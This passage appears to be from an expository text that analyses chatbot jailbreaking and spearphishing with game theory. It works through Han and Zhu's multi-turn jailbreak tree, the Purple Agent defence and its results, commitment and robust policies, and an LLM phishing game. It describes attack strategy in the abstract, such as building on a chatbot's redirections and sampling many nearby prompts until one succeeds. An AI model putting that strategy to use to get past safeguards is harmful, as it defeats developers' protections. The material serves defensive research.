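Repeated attempts are also a danger for MTDeep, which draws a new network for every image. Its tree models only one attempt. An attacker who can resend an image needs it to fool only one of the networks, and can keep sending it until that network is drawn. In the digit game, the MLP is drawn 6% of the time, so an image that fools only the MLP has about a 96% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts. Against such an attacker, adding a weak network to the mixture makes the system less safe, even though it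 raises the guarantee for a single attempt.

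## A chatbot and a jailbreaker over several turns

The attacker in MTDeep can resend one image until the defender happens to draw a weak network. Someone attacking a chatbot can also use each reply to choose the next attempt. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a chatbot to give an answer its developer wants it to refuse. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) represents the conversation as a Kuhn tree. The attacker writes a prompt, then the chatbot accepts, rejects or redirects it, and then the attacker writes the next one. The game ends in a safe, blocked or jailbroken state.

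The attacker gets 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for either of the other endings. The defender, who controls the chatbot, gets −1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, so the game is zero-sum. Because both players see everything said so far, every information set contains a single node.

### A safe reply that loses later

A chatbot redirects when it declines a request and offers something related instead. Han and Zhu warn that redirecting can prevent a jailbreak now but still lead to one later, because the attacker can build on what the chatbot offered. The probabilities in the tree below are invented, and the leaves show the defender's payoff.

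```
Attacker ── opening prompt
└── Chatbot
    ├── accept ──── jailbroken                              −1
    ├── reject ──── blocked                                  0
    └── redirect ── Attacker
                    ├── gives up ──── safe                   0
                    └── follows up ── Chance
                                      ├── recognised (70%)   0
                                      └── missed (30%)      −1
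```

The chatbot rejects the follow-up if it recognises it as part of an attack and answers otherwise. The chance node is therefore worth −0.3 to the defender and 0.3 to the attacker. The attacker prefers 0.3 to the 0 from giving up, so redirecting is worth −0.3 to the defender. Accepting is worth −1 and rejecting is worth 0, so backward induction selects rejection. A filter that checked only the current reply would rate redirecting and rejecting equally, since neither releases anything forbidden.

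Han and Zhu's own game has no chance node. Their defender can reject any prompt, including the follow-up, and under backward induction it does so whenever rejecting is the best move. Redirecting would then be worth 0, the same as rejecting. In their illustration, redirection leads to a jailbreak only because the chatbot later accepts a prompt it could have rejected. The danger they describe is real, but it comes from the defender's mistakes, which a tree with perfect information and no chance moves does not account for.

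### Two kinds of equilibrium

Han and Zhu call their solution a subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium. After every history h, meaning everything said so far, the defender chooses the reply a that solves

maximise over a: v(h, a, BR(a))

where BR(a) is the attacker's best next prompt after that reply and v is the defender's value from there on. The definition assumes that the attacker has a unique best response. With payoffs of only 0 and 1, many prompts will be equally good, but ties do no harm in a zero-sum game.

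In this definition, a round is the chatbot's reply followed by the attacker's next prompt, so the defender leads each round. But the attacker writes the first prompt of the conversation. If a round were instead a prompt followed by its reply, the attacker would lead each round, and the tree and its solution would be the same. When two players take turns and see every move, "leader" is only a label for whoever moves first in a round, and the definition gives an ordinary subgame-perfect equilibrium.

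Nobody can compute this equilibrium for real conversations, since the number of possible prompts is astronomical. Han and Zhu therefore define a local ε-equilibrium, which considers only prompts similar to the current one:

v̄ ≤ v + ε

Here v is 1 if the current conversation has led to a jailbreak and 0 if not, v̄ is the average success of nearby alternatives, and ε is a tolerance (not an attack radius). They distinguish three regimes:

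- Defender error: v = 1. The chatbot has failed although it could have blocked the prompt. The inequality holds trivially, because no average exceeds 1, so the definition excludes this case.
- Fragile safety: v = 0, but v̄ is high. The chatbot stopped this prompt, while many similar ones would have worked.
- Local equilibrium: v = 0 and v̄ is close to 0. Few similar prompts would work.

The second regime is useful because a developer who tests only one wording of a request can easily get a refusal by luck and conclude that the model is safe. The third is weaker than an ordinary ε-equilibrium, in which no deviation gains a player more than ε. With payoffs of 0 and 1 and ε below 1, that means no nearby prompt can succeed. Han and Zhu's condition instead limits the average over nearby prompts, although a best-responding attacker would use the best prompt available. If 2% of nearby prompts succeed,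 an attacker who tries 50 of them at random has a 64% chance of at least one jailbreak.

The inequality also does not account for whether the chatbot could do better with a different reply, so a chatbot that refuses every prompt satisfies it with ε = 0.

### The missing reward for useful answers

Refusing every prompt is also optimal in the full game, because it always gives the defender a payoff of 0, the highest possible. Like the CAPTCHA game without a penalty for retraining, this game leaves out the payoff that makes the defender's decision difficult.

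Suppose instead that the chatbot earns 0.2 for a full answer to an honest user and 0.1 for a redirection, which is less useful. A jailbreak still loses 1 point, as much as five good answers earn. The same prompt can come from an honest or a hostile user, so the chatbot's two nodes are in one information set, and it must choose one reply for both. If hostile users follow up as in the tree above, the chatbot's payoffs are:

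| | Honest user | Hostile user |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 0.2 | −1 |
| **Redirect** | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| **Reject** | 0 | 0 |

If a share s of the people who send this prompt are hostile, accepting is worth 0.2 − 1.2s on average and redirecting is worth 0.1 − 0.4s. The chatbot should accept if s is below 12.5%, redirect if it is between 12.5% and 25%, and reject if it is higher. At 20%, for example, accepting is worth −0.04 and redirecting is worth 0.02, so redirecting is the best reply even though hostile users will sometimes exploit it.

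This choice still depends on the later turns. If the chatbot recognised 90% of hostile follow-ups instead of 70%, redirecting would be best for any share between 10% and 50%. A developer can therefore make the first reply more helpful by improving the chatbot's ability to recognise hostile follow-ups.

### A defence that searches for attacks

Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, combines the roles of attacker and defender (red and blue in security jargon). It samples prompts, sends them to the chatbot and adds the results to a partial tree. It stores prompts that caused a jailbreak in the actual conversation, along with simulated follow-ups that would have caused one. It then blocks any new prompt that is too similar to a stored one.

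It converts each text to a vector of length 1 and measures the distance between vectors. The blocking radius is 0.35, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.94 (1 means the same direction), so only close variants of a remembered prompt fall within it.

The procedure decides only whether a prompt reaches the chatbot, which then replies as usual. It doesn't choose between accepting, rejecting and redirecting. The game describes the problem the defence is meant to solve, but the procedure doesn't calculate the defender's value by backward induction or compute the game's equilibrium.

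The experiments tested four language models, with and without the defence, against a search limited to 100 prompts. One version of the search sampled uniformly, and a guided version used earlier results to decide where to sample. The table gives the number of successful jailbreaks, averaged over five runs.

| | Uniform, no defence | Uniform, defended | Guided, no defence | Guided, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
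| **DeepSeek-V3** | 34.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 27.2 | 19.4 | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| **Qwen-Plus** | 29.4 | 7.4 | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| **Gemini-2.5-Flash** | 26.2 | 14.2 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The defence lowered the average in all eight comparisons, by 20% to 79%. It worked best on DeepSeek-V3 and worst on Llama. Llama's drop from 33.8 to 27.2 is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

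Even the good results leave many jailbreaks. In the game, one jailbreak ends play and gives the attacker the full payoff of 1, so an attacker who succeeds seven times instead of 35 has still won. The reduction is more useful to a developer who faces many impatient attackers, but that is a different game from the one in the tree.

If the defence approaches a local equilibrium as its memory fills up, the guided search's success rate against it should fall as the prompt budget grows. On DeepSeek-V3 the rate rose instead, from 10% with 50 prompts (5.0 successes) to 18% with 100 (17.7) and 20% with 200 (39.4). The uniform search's rate did fall, but only from 8.4% to 6.7%. Han and Zhu emphasise that the defence halved the number of guided jailbreaks at 200 prompts, from 79.0 to 39.4, but at 50 prompts it had cut them by 71%.

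Han and Zhu also call the defence precise, because simulated threats led to only about 9.6 blocks per run at the largest budget. Remembered jailbreaks led to another 9.6. Each of these roughly 19 blocks can directly prevent at most one jailbreak, yet the number of jailbreaks fell by almost 40. The rest of the drop must have another cause, perhaps that a block changes where the search goes next. The number of blocks during an attack is weak evidence of precision, which depends on how many harmless prompts the defence would block. Han and Zhu report no test with harmless prompts.

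### What a partial tree can prove

A successful prompt in a partial tree proves that a jailbreak exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. If the tree contains all the defender's replies but only some of the attacker's prompts, backward induction can underestimate the attacker's value, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is. It can't overestimate that value, because the missing prompts would only give the attacker more options.

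Random sampling can bound the average success rate v̄ for the distribution from which the prompts are drawn. If 300 independently sampled prompts all fail, v̄ is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to prompts found by a different search or to the attacker's best prompt.

As further evidence, Han and Zhu project the successful prompts onto a plane. The prompts form dense clusters without the defence and scattered points with it, a change they call a geometric certificate of the equilibrium. But a plot with far fewer points would look sparser even if the defence had removed jailbreaks at random. The plot also shows only prompts that the search tried, so a gap may be a safe region or one that the search didn't sample.

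A best-responding attacker would plan around the blocking rule, but the search in these experiments did not. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues found that most of the published defences they examined failed against attackers who knew and adapted to them, despite good results in their original tests. The Purple Agent's figures also come from tests against an attacker that did not adapt to the defence, so they are best read as an upper limit on its protection.

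### Committing to a whole policy

A developer fixes a chatbot's weights, instructions and filters before any conversation begins. The developer thereby commits to a policy, a rule that assigns a reply to every possible conversation. In the tree for this game, the developer moves once, at the root, and the attacker sees the policy before writing the first prompt. In Han and Zhu's equilibrium, the defender instead chooses again after every prompt, and can never carry out a threat that would leave it worse off at that point.

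Suppose a developer can respond to suspicious prompts by warning the user or suspending the account. The payoffs below are invented, and the attacker's is listed first.

```
Attacker
├── keeps to the rules ─────── 0, 0
└── probes ── Developer
              ├── warns ────── 0.3, −0.3
              └── suspends ─── −0.5, −0.4
```

A warned attacker finds a jailbreak 30% of the time. Suspending the attacker prevents this, but leaves the developer worse off than the expected harm would, because staff have to handle appeals. By backward induction, the developer warns and the attacker, expecting this, probes. The attacker gets 0.3 and the developer gets −0.3. A developer who commits to suspending gets 0, because the attacker then prefers to keep to the rules. This threat would not be credible under subgame perfection, but it works here because software carries out the policy automatically and the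 attacker knows about the policy.

Suspending every time is more than the developer needs. If the policy suspends with probability q, probing gives the attacker

0.3(1 − q) − 0.5q = 0.3 − 0.8q

which is negative once q exceeds 37.5%. Honest users also set off such rules by mistake, so the developer would want a rate only a little above that.

Commitment can multiply a player's payoff from backward induction by an arbitrarily large factor. Letchford (2013) proves this in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* with a tree in which the player who can commit moves second, as the developer does here. For example, with some payoffs that player gets 0.01 by backward induction and 0.99 by committing to a reply that would be unattractive to carry out.

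In a two-player zero-sum game, however, moving first brings no advantage, so the two approaches give the same value. With Han and Zhu's payoffs, committing at the outset would therefore gain nothing. A reward for helping honest users doesn't change this, because an attacker cannot affect that reward and still does best by minimising the developer's total. The suspension game is different because suspension hurts both players.

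The approaches also coincide when the leader moves only once, at the root, and cannot randomise, because the leader's whole policy is then that single move.

### Computing the best policy

Letchford's chapter on game trees, based on a 2010 paper with Vincent Conitzer, sorts commitment problems into easy and hard ones. With perfect information, no chance moves and no randomising, the leader can find the best policy quickly by working up from the leaves. At each node, the method records which endings the leader could bring about by committing to suitable moves below it:

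- At a leader's node, these are all the endings recorded for its branches.
- At a follower's node, an ending stays on the list only if the follower likes it at least as much as the worst punishment the leader could arrange on every other branch.

In the suspension game, the developer's node has two endings, "warns" and "suspends". At the attacker's node, "keeps to the rules" stays on the list because it gives the attacker 0, while being suspended for probing gives −0.5. "Warns" also stays because it gives the attacker 0.3, which is more than 0. "Suspends" is removed because the attacker would rather keep to the rules and get 0 than probe and get −0.5. Of the two remaining endings, the developer prefers "keeps to the rules", so it commits to suspending the attacker for probing.

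This takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of other nodes. Letchford also gives an efficient method for randomised policies in two-player games.

Chance moves make the problem NP-hard, even with two players and perfect information. Suppose a follower first decides whether to take part, and chance then picks one of many situations. In each situation, the leader can commit to an action that benefits the leader and lowers the follower's payoff by a certain amount. The follower takes part only if the average loss stays below a limit. The leader must therefore choose the situations in which to commit to this action so that its benefit is as large as possible and the follower's average loss stays within the limit. This is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit.

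Hidden information has the same effect, even without chance moves. A chatbot's tree has both, because the software usually generates replies with some randomness and the developer does not know which users are honest. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, by Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, gives exact and approximate algorithms, along with further hardness results. Linear programming can still solve zero-sum trees with perfect recall in a time that grows moderately with the size of the tree. For conversations, the size of the tree is the bigger obstacle in any case.

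A chatbot that remembers only the last few turns must treat two conversations alike if those turns match. Letchford represents such cases with a diagram in which separate branches rejoin. For two players with perfect information and no chance moves, the best policy without randomising is still easy to find in such a diagram, but finding the best randomised policy becomes NP-hard.

### Uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs

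The 37.5% suspension rate is based on a guess that losing an account lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.5. If the loss is actually 0.1, because new accounts are cheap, probing is still worth 0.15 to the attacker at that rate. The developer then gets about −0.34, worse than never suspending anybody.

Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, let the leader plan for a whole range of follower payoffs. If U is the set of payoff functions u that the follower might have, the leader solves

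maximise over x: inf over u in U of [ max over y in BR(x, u) of u_L(x, y) ]

The leader chooses a policy x, the u in U that is worst for the leader applies, and the follower best-responds to x under that u. The inner maximum means that the follower still breaks ties in the leader's favour. In the suspension game, if the attacker's loss lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the robust rate is 75%, or slightly more if the developer does not assume that the attacker breaks ties in the developer's favour. No rate deters an attacker whose loss is zero. The 75% rate doubles the number of honest users who lose their accounts by mistake.

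Kroer and colleagues tested robust policies on a patrol game with 87,927 nodes. The leader moves two patrols around a map for five rounds and gets a payoff of 1 for catching an intruder. The intruder tries to reach one of three targets, worth 5, 10 and 3. The leader allowed for an error interval of a given width around each of the intruder's payoffs. Kroer and colleagues then changed the values of the three targets and recorded the leader's worst result.

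| Width of interval | Payoff the leader expects | Worst result, changes up to 1 | Worst result, changes up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.842 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| **2** | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.417 |
| **4** | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| **40** | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A leader who trusts the estimates expects 0.842 but may get little more than half of that after a small change. With an interval of width 4, the expected payoff fell to 0.667 but stayed there in all the tests. An interval that is too narrow can leave the leader worse off than no allowance for error, as happened with a width of 2 and changes of up to 3. A developer should therefore choose a generous interval, since widening it from 2 to 4 lowered the expected payoff by only 0.021.

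Uncertainty about what the attacker wants matters only outside zero-sum games. A minimax policy limits the harm any attacker can do, so with Han and Zhu's payoffs the developer doesn't need to know what the attacker wants. The uncertainty becomes a risk when the developer relies on deterrence, which works only if the attacker has something to lose.

Kroer and colleagues also study followers who look only a few moves ahead and roughly estimate the value of the position there. An attacker who considers just the next reply would be such a follower. In Kuhn poker, against an opponent who looked one move ahead and had slightly noisy estimates, the leader could win 0.33 per hand if it knew those estimates almost exactly. When it allowed for intervals of width 1 around the estimates, the result it could guarantee fell to −0.06, about what it would get against a perfect player. A policy that exploits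 short-sighted attackers therefore needs good knowledge of how they judge a conversation. Without that knowledge, a robust policy falls back to the ordinary equilibrium.

### A game in which the sender leads

In *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025), the attacker leads. The example is spearphishing, in which a sender sends a deceptive message to one particular person, who then clicks on a malicious link or ignores it. The sender chooses instructions for a language model that writes the message, and the receiver chooses instructions for a second model that assesses the message and decides whether to click. The sender gets a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

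This order fits a receiver who sees the message before deciding. It would change if the model included the receiver's employer, who installs filters and trains staff before any message arrives. Jailbreaking has the same ambiguity. Zhu describes it here as a game led by the user, whereas Han and Zhu make the defender the leader. The user leads if each move is a single message, and the developer leads if the first move is setting the chatbot's policy.

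A sender seldom knows how the receiver will judge a message, so Zhu replaces the known best response with a conjecture. A conjectural equilibrium has two conditions:

- The sender's instructions are the best ones if the conjecture is right.
- The conjecture is the closest to the receiver's actual behaviour among those the sender considers, averaged over the messages that these instructions produce.

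The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

Zhu illustrates the equilibrium with assumed numbers and reports no experiment. The sender's model produces one message 94% of the time, and the receiver clicks on it with probability 27%, which gives an expected success rate of 0.94 × 0.27, or 25.4%. That figure leaves out clicks on the other 6% of messages, so the full rate in the example could be anywhere from 25.4% to 31.4%.

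The second condition tests the conjecture only on messages that the sender sends. Suppose the receiver clicks on one kind of message 25% of the time and on another 40% of the time, but the sender believes that the second would get only 10%. The sender therefore always uses the first kind, sees the expected 25%, and has no reason to revise the conjecture. Both conditions hold, although a leader who knew the receiver's real responses would switch to the second kind. A low success rate in such an equilibrium may reflect the sender's mistake more than the receiver's caution, and it could rise as soon as the sender experiments.
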